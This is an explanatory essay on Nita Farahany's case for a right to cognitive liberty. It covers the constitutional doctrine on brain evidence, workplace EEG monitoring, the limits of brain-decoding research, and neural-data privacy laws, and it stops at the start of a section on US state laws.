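# Nita Farahany on cognitive liberty and the governance of AI and neurotechnology

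## What does Farahany mean by a right to cognitive liberty?

Cognitive liberty is a proposed human right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. Nita A. Farahany, who holds a chair in law and philosophy at Duke University, is one of its leading advocates. She served on the US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues from 2010 to 2017 and was president of the International Neuroethics Society from 2019 to 2021, according to a biography from Spivey Consulting, a law-school admissions firm. She argued for the right in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), a book for general readers. Her concern has since spread beyond brain sensors. Her spring 2026 course, which she opened to the public, covers AI that affects mental privacy and psychological wellbeing, according to Duke Today's *Nita Farahany Wants to Protect Our Brain Data* (2026).

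### Sensors and decoding

The book is mainly about neurotechnology, meaning implanted or wearable devices that record or alter activity in the brain or nervous system. Most wearable devices use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the head. Each neuron that fires produces a tiny electrical discharge. Farahany explained on the podcast 80,000 Hours that when a person thinks or feels something, hundreds of thousands of neurons fire together, and the sensors pick up the combined pattern. The skull blocks much of the signal, and blinks and muscle twitches add noise. A medical EEG cap may have 64 or 128 sensors, with gel under each. A headband or a pair of earbuds has only a few sensors, used without gel.

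Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood as active parts of the brain use it up. It reaches much deeper than EEG, but it is slow and the person has to lie inside a large scanner.

Both recordings have to be decoded, which means using an algorithm, now usually machine learning, to infer a mental state or its content from the signals. Researchers record people in known conditions, such as relaxed and stressed, or thinking "yes" and thinking "no", and train a program to tell the patterns apart. The program then sorts new recordings, usually after some calibration to the wearer. Inferring that someone is drowsy is far easier than inferring which sentence they have in mind.

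### An older idea

Wrye Sententia, a neuroethicist, and Richard Glen Boire, a lawyer, coined the term "cognitive liberty" around the turn of the century, before Farahany adopted it, and founded the Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics to promote it. They were as concerned with drugs as with machines. Sententia held that nobody should have to take a psychoactive drug or submit to a technology that acts directly on the brain, and that the law should not stop anybody from choosing to, as long as they don't harm others. Boire filed a brief with the US Supreme Court in *Sell v. United States*, a case about forcibly medicating a defendant to make him fit for trial.

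Later writers moved the idea towards general legal theory. In 2013 the legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz described its main claim as the right to "self-determine what is on (and in) one's mind" (quoted in a literature survey, Lawrence 2025). Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued that the right should bind companies and private individuals as well as the state, and proposed a new crime of severe interference with another person's mind. In 2017 Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity as human rights. Such proposals are now called neurorights.

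In *The Battle for Your Brain* (Farahany and Grimm, 2024), an interview with the retired federal judge Paul Grimm about her book of the same name, Farahany says, "I first proposed cognitive liberty in 2012." She entered the debate that year, when the term was already about a decade old. She came to it through criminal procedure, where the question was whether the US Constitution would stop the police from taking evidence from a suspect's brain.

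### The silent suspect

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from compelling a person to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the Supreme Court limited this privilege to testimony. Police may not force a confession, but they may have a doctor draw a suspect's blood, because blood is physical evidence. In *Incriminating Thoughts* (2012), Farahany argued that neuroscience makes this distinction unworkable, because a recording of brain activity is physical evidence of what someone knows.

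*Incriminating Thoughts* opens with an invented murder. A home security camera films two masked men and a woman. One of the men kills her with a hammer that has an unusual patterned handle. The police suspect her husband, who refuses to speak during interrogation. They could put an EEG headset on him and show him pictures of hammers. People's brains tend to produce an electrical response called the P300 roughly 300 milliseconds after they see a familiar item among unfamiliar ones. If only the patterned hammer triggers this response, an examiner will infer that the husband has seen that hammer before.

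On a literal reading of *Schmerber*, the police have done no more than take a sample. Farahany proposed replacing the testimonial/physical split with a spectrum of four kinds of evidence:

- identifying, such as a person's physical features
- automatic, such as an emotional reaction that arises without conscious processing
- memorialized, such as papers, photographs and memories
- uttered, meaning a response made aloud or silently

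She placed "guilty knowledge", which the hammer test is meant to detect, under memorialized evidence. She predicted that the privilege would not cover identifying, automatic or even voluntarily memorialized evidence.

The prediction rests on the theory of the privilege that Farahany thought best fitted the case law. Under that theory, the Constitution excuses a suspect's silence because a guilty person would otherwise have to choose between lying, contempt of court and self-incrimination. The husband in the headset faces no such choice because nobody needs him to answer. Farahany found this result disturbing and did not defend it as just. She concluded that the existing constitutional structure was unlikely to protect mental privacy.

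The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures, looked little better. Courts tend to treat private information like the contents of a closed container and ask only whether it was hidden. In *Searching Secrets*, Farahany (2012) suggested that copyright law gives a better description because it also considers who authored the information, and authors have an interest in deciding whether to disclose it. This gives a diary a strong claim to protection, but Farahany acknowledges that it leaves a gap for information people generate without composing it, such as a GPS trail or a brain signal like the husband's P300. Even where the amendment applies, a warrant will usually satisfy it.

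### The three parts of the right

By the time of the book, Farahany had moved from the US Constitution to international human rights, and cognitive liberty now had three parts. Each interprets a right that international law already recognises more broadly. She sets out this approach in Nautilus' *Will neurotech force us to update human rights?*.

**Self-determination** has mostly been a collective right in international law, held by peoples. Farahany would make it an individual right over one's own brain and mental experiences. It includes access to information about one's brain, which most people now lack, and the freedom to change one's brain. Her examples of such changes range from having a glass of wine to going to law school. She does not describe this right as absolute. According to the account of the book in Reason's *Who Owns Your Brain Data?*, people may dull their own minds with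 drugs as long as they do not interfere with others' rights or neglect duties such as caring for a dependent child.

The right to privacy is well established, but no treaty states that it extends to the mind, and Farahany wants that made explicit. Mental privacy protects people against others gaining access to their mental states. It is a relative right, so a court or legislature can weigh it against other interests. A headset maker could not treat use of its product as consent to every use of the data and would need explicit consent for each purpose. People could still give their data away, and Farahany says she is content with that if the choice is informed.

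Courts have applied the right to freedom of thought mainly to religion and belief. Farahany reads it as protecting thoughts themselves from interception, manipulation and punishment. This part of cognitive liberty is absolute, so no public interest can outweigh it, but she limits it to what a person is literally thinking or seeing in the mind.

The boundary between mental privacy and freedom of thought therefore matters a lot, because a government can sometimes justify intruding on the first but never on the second. A drowsiness score seems to fall under mental privacy, and a silently rehearsed sentence under freedom of thought. Much of what a sensor might detect, such as a flash of disgust at a political advertisement, lies somewhere between.

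Farahany counted the freedom to alter one's own brain as part of cognitive liberty well before the book. A concept paper, Farahany (2014), *The Costs of Changing Our Minds*, described cognitive liberty as an interest distinct from ordinary liberty that courts only dimly recognised. The finished article, Farahany (2019), *The Costs of Changing Our Minds*, applies the idea to propranolol, a blood-pressure drug that may weaken the fear attached to a new memory if a patient takes it within hours of a trauma. Farahany considers whether a rape victim who declines the drug and later develops post-traumatic stress disorder should receive lower damages when she sues her attacker. Tort law would reduce the damages of a stabbing victim who unreasonably refused to have the wound treated. Courts have hesitated to treat emotional suffering the same way, some citing autonomy, and Farahany offers cognitive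 liberty as the principle behind their hesitation. On that principle, the victim should be free to take the drug, and the law needs a reason to penalise her for keeping her memory as it is.

Farahany takes a similarly permissive view of cognitive enhancement, which she does not regard as cheating. When a reviewer in the *New York Review of Books* objected that the enhancers do not work, she replied on 80,000 Hours that this was irrelevant, because her claim was about what would be permissible if they did.

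### The argument and its weak joint

Farahany's case for the right begins with the idea that people use the privacy of their minds to try out ideas, form an identity and correct their first reactions. Someone working to overcome a prejudice, for example, would not want a device to report a prejudiced reaction before they could reconsider it. Other freedoms depend on this privacy, and Farahany's 2019 abstract describes cognitive liberty as the interest that secures "many of our most cherished freedoms".

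Farahany told Thought Economics that John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) assumes others cannot penetrate the mind, and in a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy she called for an update to Mill. Her reason is that sensors and algorithms can now penetrate the mind, or soon will. If they can't, her argument is less urgent, though the principle might survive.

People who know that others can see their thoughts may "attempt to censor" them, according to a passage from the book that Stanford Law School's *Orwell's Last Fortress of Freedom* quotes. A government with the same access could punish thought crimes. Farahany also gives a workplace example. An employer offers a 2% raise to a worker wearing company earbuds with EEG sensors. The worker hides her delight and asks for 10%. The employer checks the recording, sees joy at the first figure and fear at the second, and holds at 2%, although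 the firm could easily afford more. Neither the constitutional doctrine that Farahany examined in 2012 nor the usual reading of freedom of thought would do much to protect the worker.

The last premise is that protecting one person's cognitive liberty takes nothing away from other people. "My right to cognitive liberty doesn't trade off with yours," she says in the Farahany and Grimm interview. She contrasts it with abortion, where the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision, as she reads it, rested on a belief that two human beings' rights conflict. She also contrasts it with mask rules in the pandemic, which many people saw as a sacrifice of individual liberty to the group.

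This is sound as a claim about who can hold the right, since a worker who keeps her brain data private takes no privacy from her colleagues. But a right also restricts what other people may do, and some of them have good reasons to do it. For example, a company called SmartCap sells an EEG band that lorry drivers can wear inside a cap or hard hat. It scores the wearer from 1 (hyper-alert) to 5 (asleep), and both driver and manager can see the result. Farahany told 80,000 Hours that more than 5,000 companies had used SmartCap's products. She also said that the driver's mental privacy is probably not stronger than society's interest in keeping a sleeping driver off the road, provided the device measures only wakefulness. This trade-off is sensible, and it follows from her classing mental privacy as a relative right.

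Criminal investigations are a harder case. Farahany rejects giving the police general access to brain data to solve more crimes, but she leaves open whether they might examine a suspect's brain for information about a bomb that is about to go off. She treats this as a question of when mental privacy should yield. But if recognising the bomb counts as a thought, then reading it is interception, which her absolute right to freedom of thought forbids whatever the stakes. The same uncertainty applies to the example of the husband and the hammer.

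One person's cognitive liberty can also conflict with another's. A student is free to refuse stimulants, but refusing becomes a greater disadvantage as more classmates take them. The philosopher Michael Sandel has described a related worry, that enhancement could divide people into two classes, those with access to it and those without. Farahany says she understands the arguments about coercion but does not think a ban is the answer, and she denies that life is a zero-sum game. She is surely right about meditation, but not about a competitive exam with a fixed number of places. The claim that nobody loses is most convincing in the case she usually has in mind, where a company wants a consumer's data for advertising.

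### Is a new right necessary?

Many American legal scholars had more confidence in existing rights than Farahany did. Shen (2013), in *Neuroscience, Mental Privacy, and the Law*, agreed with what he called the weight of scholarly opinion that the Fourth and Fifth Amendments probably both protect people against the involuntary use of brain-imaging evidence. He also warned that too much talk of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Minority Report* could separate the legal debate from the science. Blitz (2017), in *Searching Minds by Scanning Brains*, found the Fifth Amendment question unclear but the Fourth Amendment question easier, because a brain scan is a search and the difficulty is deciding how much protection people should have against it.

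Fox and Farahany disagree about the purpose of the Fifth Amendment privilege. In *The Right to Silence Protects Mental Control*, Fox (2010) shared Farahany's intuition that police may not pull incriminating thoughts out of a suspect's head. Fox noted that the excuse theory fails to explain this intuition and sought a better theory, arguing that the right to silence already protects a person's control over their own mind. Farahany kept the excuse theory as the best description of the cases and concluded that the law falls short. She told Dahlberg, for *A Search Warrant For Your Brain?* (2015), that the Supreme Court would have to settle such questions.

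An Indian court convicted a defendant named Sharma of murder partly on the basis of a brain test that was supposed to detect memories of the crime. According to the teaching notes *Memory Evidence*, the Indian Supreme Court held in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010) that results from such tests are inadmissible if the person did not consent. The court applied the constitution's existing protections for silence and personal liberty and did not create a new right to cognitive liberty.

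Farahany can accept most of this. She answers the charge of redundancy by saying that the old rights need an updated interpretation, and in *Selvi* a court supplied one. It is still disputed whether courts will do so reliably when nobody has told them to. She thinks an explicit right gives judges, legislators and companies a common name for a problem they have been handling piecemeal.

Another objection is that new rights weaken old ones. If every worrying technology leads to a new human right, governments may come to treat all human rights as aspirations. Ienca and Andorno discussed this danger of "rights inflation" when they proposed their four rights. In 2022 Bublitz, despite his earlier work on cognitive liberty, argued against adopting the neurorights proposed by a campaign based at Columbia University, preferring to give more substance to existing rights. The criticism applies less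 to Farahany's version than to most, because its parts are interpretations of rights already in the treaties. However, the umbrella term "cognitive liberty" is new to the treaties, and she wants states to recognise it.

The more serious difficulty is that a right covering drugs, earbuds, interrogation, tort damages and social media may be too broad for a judge to apply. Casey Hardison, on trial in England for making LSD and other drugs, argued that cognitive liberty was part of the freedom of thought in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court dismissed this as a "portmanteau defence", and he received a 20-year sentence. Farahany's ban on manipulation raises the same problem, since advertisers, teachers and friends all try to change people's minds. She concedes in the Farahany and Grimm interview that it will be hard to say when influence becomes a violation. She proposes obtaining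 companies' data on how their products affect people before drawing the line.

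## How much can AI and brain sensors reveal about a person's thoughts?

Farahany's argument depends on the claim that sensors and algorithms can reveal what people think. She made that claim to business and political leaders at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos on 19 January 2023, in the session *Ready for Brain Transparency?* (2023), moderated by Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*. According to the World Economic Forum's *They're already here* (2016), she had asked people at Davos years earlier how they would feel if a boss insisted on monitoring their brains.

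### The Davos talk

The talk opened with an animated film about an office worker whose earbuds record her brain activity. Farahany retold the story in TED's *Can AI read your mind?* (2024). The worker notices something odd in her sleep data and writes to her doctor. She daydreams about a colleague, and a message on her screen warns her about office romances. Her boss, who can also see her data, gives her a bonus for her brain metrics. The next day the police arrest a co-worker on suspicion of fraud. The worker has been secretly planning a start-up with him, and the brain activity of people who work closely together can synchronise. She worries that the authorities will treat the synchrony as evidence against her.

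Farahany told the audience that the technology for this future already existed. "What you think, what you feel — it's all just data," she said, as quoted in The Sociable's *Hackable humans at WEF* (2023). She said wearable devices could detect whether someone was happy, sad or angry, and could decode faces "in your mind", simple shapes, and the PIN for a bank account. Futurism, a technology news site, reported a qualification that many other accounts left out: "we can't literally decode complex thoughts just yet."

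Farahany named safety as the main benefit and gave the example of a fatal crash caused by a lorry driver who fell asleep. She also hoped for progress against neurological disease and mental illness. She described a robot at Penn State that hands out tasks more slowly when a worker's brain activity indicates stress. As safeguards, she wanted employees to decide whether to use attention-tracking devices, and companies to act as if a right to mental privacy already existed. For example, a company that monitored for fatigue should collect nothing else.

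A four-and-a-half-minute clip then spread on Telegram, with a caption about bosses using brain data to make workers "more productive". Blaze Media's *What you think, what you feel* said the event "hypes" an era in which companies monitor employees' thoughts and emotions. Futurism called Farahany's enthusiasm "offputting" and thought her rhetoric would placate people into accepting surveillance.

In *Will brainwave data from earpods be used for workplace surveillance?* (2023), Black Dot Research checked the clip against the full recording, which is just over half an hour long, and found that the clip misrepresented her. She had argued against using brain monitoring for surveillance, said that productivity tracking undermines morale, and proposed "putting it in the hands of employees". Even Blaze Media acknowledged that she wanted attention tracking to be optional. But Black Dot Research went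 too far when it labelled the prediction of workplace surveillance false, since Farahany herself had pointed out that some employers already do it.

Futurism made a stronger argument than the people who shared the clip. In the talk, Farahany said that productivity surveillance had become the norm, "maybe with good reason", and cited a survey in which nine out of ten employees admitted wasting time at work. Futurism also asked why employees who have no say over monitoring now would have one later. Thompson joked that, as a CEO, he was sure all CEOs would use the technology responsibly, and Farahany laughed along with the audience.

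Farahany is less ambiguous in the book, where she uses the example of the 2% raise to argue that employees cannot bargain fairly with a boss who has their brain data. Discussing that chapter with 80,000 Hours, she called corporate surveillance of employees' brains "super creepy and problematic". Futurism itself later described her as a critic of neurotechnology.

### Employers and governments

Farahany accepts workplace monitoring for fatigue but little beyond that. She told 80,000 Hours that companies already sell employers earbuds that track whether a worker is focused, bored or daydreaming. Because people also use the earbuds for conference calls, they forget about the tracking. After she presented the chapter at Davos, the chief executive of a company she did not name told her that it had tried such a product on more than 1,000 employees and had used the results in hiring and firing.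 She also imagines an employer combining data on synchronised brain activity with other surveillance to spot workers organising a union.

Farahany's examples of compulsory use come mostly from China. She said in the Stanford Law School discussion that factories there had required workers to wear EEG headsets and punished them for what the readings showed. She also cited a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* report on a class of ten- and eleven-year-olds whose headsets sent attention scores to their teacher, their parents and the state. She asked the audience to set aside whether the headsets "even showed any real data", because a child who believes the state is monitoring her brain may censor herself anyway.

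Police in the United Arab Emirates have put EEG headsets on suspects and looked for signs that they recognised details of a crime, much like the hammer test in Farahany's 2012 article. She says this has "apparently" contributed to murder convictions. She also described a defendant with an epilepsy implant who asked its manufacturer for the brain data, hoping to prove that an apparent assault was a seizure, but she had not been able to verify the case.

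Armed forces also fund research on EEG that might register a target before the observer is aware of it, and on "brain biometrics", which would let someone unlock a secure system by thinking of a chosen sentence. As far as Farahany knows, no military uses such systems at scale.

### From a signal to a thought

In her interview with Grimm, Farahany distinguishes between how reliably a sensor detects brain activity and how well an algorithm can interpret it. Newer algorithms handle the noise in EEG better because they learn to recognize blinks, which they can then filter out or use as an extra clue. This improves the result, but it also means that an accurate fatigue score may be based partly on blinking as well as brain activity.

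Farahany told Grimm that neurotechnology is "very reliable at detecting brain states" and "very good at fatigue". On 80,000 Hours she was more cautious and called workplace measurement "somewhat of a mess". Researchers identified the patterns for boredom or attention with medical-grade EEG. Companies look for the same patterns with far fewer electrodes, and she said many neuroscientists doubt the quality of the data.

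Both descriptions can be right, because some states are easier to check than others. A developer can check a drowsiness score by seeing whether the driver soon closes their eyes or drifts out of the lane, but boredom has no such outward test. According to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* (2025), EEG can reveal alertness, focus, tiredness and anxiety. Ramses Alcaide, whose company Neurable sells EEG headphones, told the magazine that AI has made EEG usable in everyday settings. But even an accurate attention score needs interpretation, because a worker whose mind wanders may be idle or may be solving a problem.

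Faces and PINs are harder to decode, and at Davos Farahany made it sound easier than it is. Blaze Media pointed to a 2018 experiment at the University of Toronto Scarborough, in which Dan Nemrodov recorded people's EEG while they looked at pictures of faces. A machine-learning program then reconstructed the faces from the recordings. But a face someone is looking at is much easier to decode than one they are remembering. Farahany gave a better description later at Stanford, where she spoke of "very hazy views" of what someone is looking at or thinking about.

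The P300, a brain response to familiar items, could in principle reveal a person's PIN. Someone would have to show a headset wearer a series of digits and see which ones trigger the response. A malicious game could do this to a player wearing a headset. But a headset that records all day cannot pick the PIN out of passing thoughts if the wearer isn't shown the digits.

### The 2023 language decoder

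In the book, Farahany was careful to say that neurotechnology "isn't mind reading". She told Grimm that she no longer thought this was true. The main reason was a study that Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published in *Nature Neuroscience* on 1 May 2023. They had built a "semantic decoder", which UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023) describes as a system that translates brain activity into a continuous stream of text. It works by guessing and checking:

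1. Three people lay in an fMRI scanner and listened to 16 hours of spoken stories, according to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*.
2. GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, turned the words of the stories into lists of numbers representing their meaning. For each person, the researchers trained a separate program to predict the brain activity that a given meaning would produce.
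3. The person then heard a new story. GPT-1 proposed words that might come next, and the program predicted the scan that each would produce.
4. The decoder kept the words whose predicted scans best matched the real one, and repeated the process.

The language model makes up for the slowness of fMRI. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, Rainer Goebel, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, compared this to a word processor correcting misspelled words.

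Farahany told 80,000 Hours that the decoder could reconstruct whole paragraphs of what someone was imagining or thinking with accuracy of "80%-plus". According to an editor's note on the transcript, this figure comes from BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of two texts, and the decoder did even better on word error rate. The claim about word error rate appears to be a misreading, because a high rate is bad. The rate is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in the original, so a perfect transcript scores 0. Andy Matuschak's notes on the study give the decoder's rate as 0.92 to 0.94. He considers the measure misleading here because the decoder is designed to capture the gist.

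A BERTScore of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the meaning is correct. In *Open-vocabulary Auditory Neural Decoding Using fMRI-prompted LLM* (2024), researchers gave their system the actual text instead of a brain scan, and it still scored only about 0.82 to 0.85. Bad output can score nearly as well. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) compares fMRI decoders built on different language models. Two of them had word-overlap scores of only 0.07 and 0.12, yet their BERTScores were 0.811 and 0.825. A BERTScore therefore needs a baseline for comparison. For *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from MEG signals* (2023), researchers had a language model write 500 texts per trial using random numbers in place of brain data, then counted how often these texts scored higher than the real decoder's output.

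The errors also matter for the uses that worry Farahany, because a police officer could not rely on a decoded transcript to learn who hit whom. "It doesn't know who is doing what to whom," Huth said of the decoder, according to Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people's thoughts using brain scans*. In one passage, a narrator wonders whether to scream, cry or run away, but instead says "leave me alone". In the decoded version, the narrator screams and cries, and a woman says something similar to the narrator.

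Most of the evidence comes from people listening to stories. The researchers also tested the decoder on participants silently telling themselves stories and watching silent films. It produced rough versions of both, which suggests that it picks up meaning rather than the sound of words. Goebel called this part of the study exploratory and said it had many more errors.

Participants could also make the decoder's output unusable by thinking about animals or imagining telling a story of their own, HealthITAnalytics reports. A decoder trained on other people's brains "performed barely above chance", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Researchers Use AI to Decode Words From Brain Scans*.

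"Mind reading" fairly describes what the decoder did with a willing participant, if the term includes getting the rough idea of a story. It does not fit the suspect or employee whom Farahany wants to protect, because that person could resist the decoder by thinking about animals while in the scanner. She also told 80,000 Hours that the team had achieved high accuracy with synthetic data for functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), a more portable way to measure blood flow in the brain. The university's announcement reported only Huth's expectation that the approach "should translate" to fNIRS, at lower resolution.

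Training is already less of an obstacle, as UT Austin reports that later work cut it from 16 hours to about one. Tang asked for privacy policies while the technology was still "in such an early state", according to Medical Xpress' *Brain activity decoder can reveal stories in people's minds* (2023).

### Decoding in 2025 and 2026

Implants get a much clearer signal than any headset. Scientific American reported that roughly 90 people had received one over two decades to control devices such as computers, robotic arms and synthetic voices. As of November 2025, no implant had approval for general clinical use. Most implants record from the motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles, so a speech implant usually decodes an attempt to speak rather than a private thought.

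Richard Andersen's group at the California Institute of Technology decoded a very small vocabulary of inner speech from the parietal cortex of two people. Another of the group's volunteers, Nancy Smith, who was paralysed, played a virtual piano by imagining the keystrokes. The system detected her intention hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to play, and she said the piano seemed to play itself.

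AI also makes it harder to tell whose words an implant is producing. One Neuralink volunteer who cannot speak converses at normal speed with help from the chatbot Grok, which suggests and drafts replies. Farahany told Scientific American that she now worries more about what happens on such a device than about where the data goes. A chatbot that helps with everything a person says could gradually change how they think.

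The best recent results from sensors outside the skull come from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce. MEG is as fast as EEG and the skull blurs its signal less, but it normally needs a large machine in a shielded room. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) used data from 723 people who read or listened to a total of five million words. They found MEG easier to decode than EEG, and reading easier than listening. *Thought-deciphering via EEG-to-text alignment* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a program tried to match brain recordings to the audio people had heard. The right answer was among its top ten guesses up to 70.7% of the time with MEG, but only 25.7% with EEG.

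Brain decoding is still improving quickly. *Technical Report on RUNE* (Yang and Duan, 2026) describes a MEG decoder that puts the correct word in its top ten guesses 64% of the time, 17 percentage points better than an earlier system. Part of the gain came from changing how the decoder chooses between words, without changing how it represents the brain data.

Choosing a single word is harder. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) reports 22.3% accuracy when a program decodes the words of a sentence together and 9.5% when it decodes them one at a time. The program also had the timing of each word, which someone trying to read silent thoughts would not have.

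Farahany told 80,000 Hours that "the more powerful the AI, the more powerful the decoding," and noted that the Texas team had used only GPT-1. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, a language model with three billion parameters did slightly better than one with eight billion. A good language model can also write plausible sentences from almost no information. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, describes tests in which EEG-to-text systems got similar word-overlap scores whether their input was real EEG or noise. Better AI helps, but it cannot recover information the sensor never recorded. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that more brain data consistently improved decoding, so a company with millions of headset users might have an advantage that no laboratory has.

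The consumer device that Farahany mentions most often is a wristband for controlling computers, which she saw the start-up CTRL-labs demonstrate in 2018. Meta later bought the company. The wristband uses electromyography (EMG), which measures electrical activity in the muscles, not the brain. Farahany says that it "picks up brain activity as it goes from your brain down your arm". The command does start in the brain, but by the time it reaches the wrist it is an instruction to move the hand. The wristband might detect a movement too slight to see, but it cannot detect a thought that the wearer does not intend to act on. Farahany includes such sensors in her broader category of cognitive biometrics because companies can combine the sensor data with other data to infer mental states.

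### Is the alarm premature?

In 2023, Francisco Pereira of the US National Institute of Mental Health told Smithsonian Magazine that he did not expect people to use the Texas decoder to violate privacy, and Tara Spires-Jones of the University of Edinburgh said there was probably "a very long way to go" before anyone needed to worry about scanners detecting their thoughts. Goebel thought the danger would come from implants. Maryam Shanechi, who builds AI models of brain activity at the University of Southern California, is sceptical of predictions that implants will soon infer people's inner lives. She told Scientific American that decoding is "not magic" because training data limits what a decoder can detect.

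Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who has known Farahany since 2006, pointed out in the Stanford discussion that people constantly read each other's minds from faces and body language, and do it badly. Mock jurors detect lies with about 54% accuracy. In one set of trials a few people scored 80%, but when researchers retested them six months later, their first scores did not predict their second. Greely still thought that brain sensors were "not there", and he had yet to see the application that would make everybody want one. But he had come to think that Farahany would be right eventually, and he was beginning to worry that it would be sooner than he had expected. He supported working on standards and model laws now.

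Michael McConnell, who chaired the discussion, predicted that Americans would give up their mental privacy voluntarily, as they had given up their location data. Farahany largely agreed. She described an IKEA promotion in Brussels in which customers could buy a limited-edition rug only if an EEG headset showed that they loved it. Customers enjoyed the promotion, and by her account nobody asked what would happen to the data.

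The sceptics are right that no wearable device can transcribe a person's thoughts, and Farahany said much the same about continuous language in the TED interview. But an employer can dismiss someone over a bad attention score whether or not it is accurate, and a wrong score may be worse for the employee. Her warning about such uses is therefore not premature. Her warning about silent speech is more speculative. The case for acting early there is that companies may keep today's recordings and decode them later with better software.

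Farahany also told Greely that the application he was waiting for already existed. She said it was generative AI, which can infer a great deal about its users from conversation alone.

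## Which laws has Farahany sought, and what has been adopted?

Farahany wants people to hold the rights to their own brain data and companies to obtain explicit consent for each use of it. She also wants cognitive liberty to be an international right that each country puts into effect through its own laws.

Most laws passed so far protect only neural data, meaning data recorded directly from the brain or nervous system. Farahany thinks this is too narrow, because a company can often learn the same information from a different sensor.

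### Cognitive biometric data

In the *Neuron* article *Beyond neural data*, Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024) propose a legal category called cognitive biometric data. It consists of neural data, plus data from other biometric sensors and biosensors, that could "be processed and used to infer mental states", including thoughts, emotions, desires and intentions. The category covers heart-rate readings from a watch, which can indicate emotional arousal, and eye tracking by a virtual-reality headset, which can show what catches the wearer's attention.

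Magee and colleagues argue that existing laws are narrow because they borrow their definitions from medicine and science. Separating a brain signal from a heartbeat is useful in science, but it matters less for privacy if both show that someone is anxious. When Colorado protected neural data in 2024, its legislature called the data "extremely sensitive" because it can reveal health, emotions and mental states. Magee and colleagues point out that eye-tracking data can reveal the same things.

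California law can treat the same information about a person differently depending on whether it comes from neural data. Suppose a Californian company sells gamers an EEG headband and a heart-rate watch. Both report that a player is highly stressed, and the company wants to use this to target advertisements. The headband's recording is neural data, which the law treats as sensitive personal information. The player can therefore tell the company to use it only as far as is reasonably necessary to provide the product, according to a summary of the law in Haynes Boone's *Issar, Shugrue, Houghtlin in Risk Management Magazine on Neural Data Privacy Laws* (2026). The watch's reading is not neural data, because the law's definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural sources. It might still be protected as health data, but the company could argue that it sells games and did not collect the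 reading for health purposes.

Magee and colleagues also read the privacy policies of 17 makers of brain-computer interfaces, virtual-reality headsets and fitness wearables. All the brain-interface and fitness companies collected cognitive biometric data in at least some circumstances. Six of the 17 said they might use personal data for marketing, and two of these, Samsung and WHOOP, indicated that this included biometric data. Only Apple explicitly said that it encrypted biometric data so that its own employees could not read it.

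### Safeguards and consent

The article proposes a "privacy floor" of four safeguards:

- informed consent, which people give by opting in
- limits on how much data a company collects and what it uses the data for
- rights to see, correct and delete data
- secure storage

Magee and colleagues took all of these measures from existing privacy laws, which they surveyed in 23 jurisdictions. All 23 required secure storage, and 17 required both notice and opt-in consent for sensitive data. A legislature with a privacy law could therefore adopt much of the proposal by adding cognitive biometric data to that law's list of sensitive data.

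They also recommend that devices either process raw recordings locally or encrypt them so that the company cannot read them. Apple's Vision Pro headset, for example, collects data on what users select but not on everything they look at. They acknowledge that a company could still have the device calculate a stress score and send only the score to its servers. The wearer's main protection would then be the right to refuse consent.

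Consent is a weak protection when people agree to things they have not read or cannot practically refuse. In *Mental privacy* (2025), Szoszkiewicz and Yuste give the example of someone who consents to a meditation headset collecting data in the morning. The same consent lets the headset keep recording signs of anxiety later in the day, and the wearer often has no practical way to inspect or delete the recordings. Among other measures, they suggest regulating all neurotechnology as medical devices, so that the stricter rules for medical data apply.

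Magee and colleagues agree that click-through forms often leave people uninformed. They want to let users change their choices at any time and share their data for payment. This might work for a customer choosing between headbands, but it would do less for the worker in Farahany's salary example, whose employer could make the earbuds a condition of the job. She needs a ban on certain uses that applies whether or not she has signed a form.

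### Chile's constitution and the Emotiv case

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court unanimously ordered Emotiv, which makes consumer EEG headsets, to delete the neural data of a consumer who was a former Chilean senator. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste report that the court found that collecting the data had violated protections for mental privacy. Magee and colleagues call the deletion "a direct consequence" of the new legislation.

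The ruling shows that a court can enforce a right to mental privacy against a company. But the constitutional text is about brain activity, so a Chilean who wanted a smartwatch maker to delete a stress score would probably have to rely on other laws.

The Neurorights Foundation, a US campaign group that Yuste works with, lobbied for Chile's amendment. It also co-sponsored California's law, according to its *California Governor Gavin Newsom Signs the Nation’s Strongest Neurorights Bill into Law* (2024). These laws follow the foundation's focus on neural data rather than the wider category Farahany prefers.

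Szoszkiewicz and Yuste defend that focus by arguing that neural data is uniquely sensitive because it includes subconscious and involuntary activity, and so can expose things people do not know about themselves. This is true, but people do not control their pupils or heart rate either. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste also argue that any data that reveals a person's thoughts deserves the same absolute protection as the thoughts themselves, a principle that supports Farahany's category at least as well as their own.

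A better reason to treat brain recordings differently is that they can contain more information. Researchers have decoded the rough meaning of a silently told story from brain scans, which nobody could do from a pulse. This may justify stricter rules for brain recordings, but it does not justify leaving other sensors out.

### The US state laws

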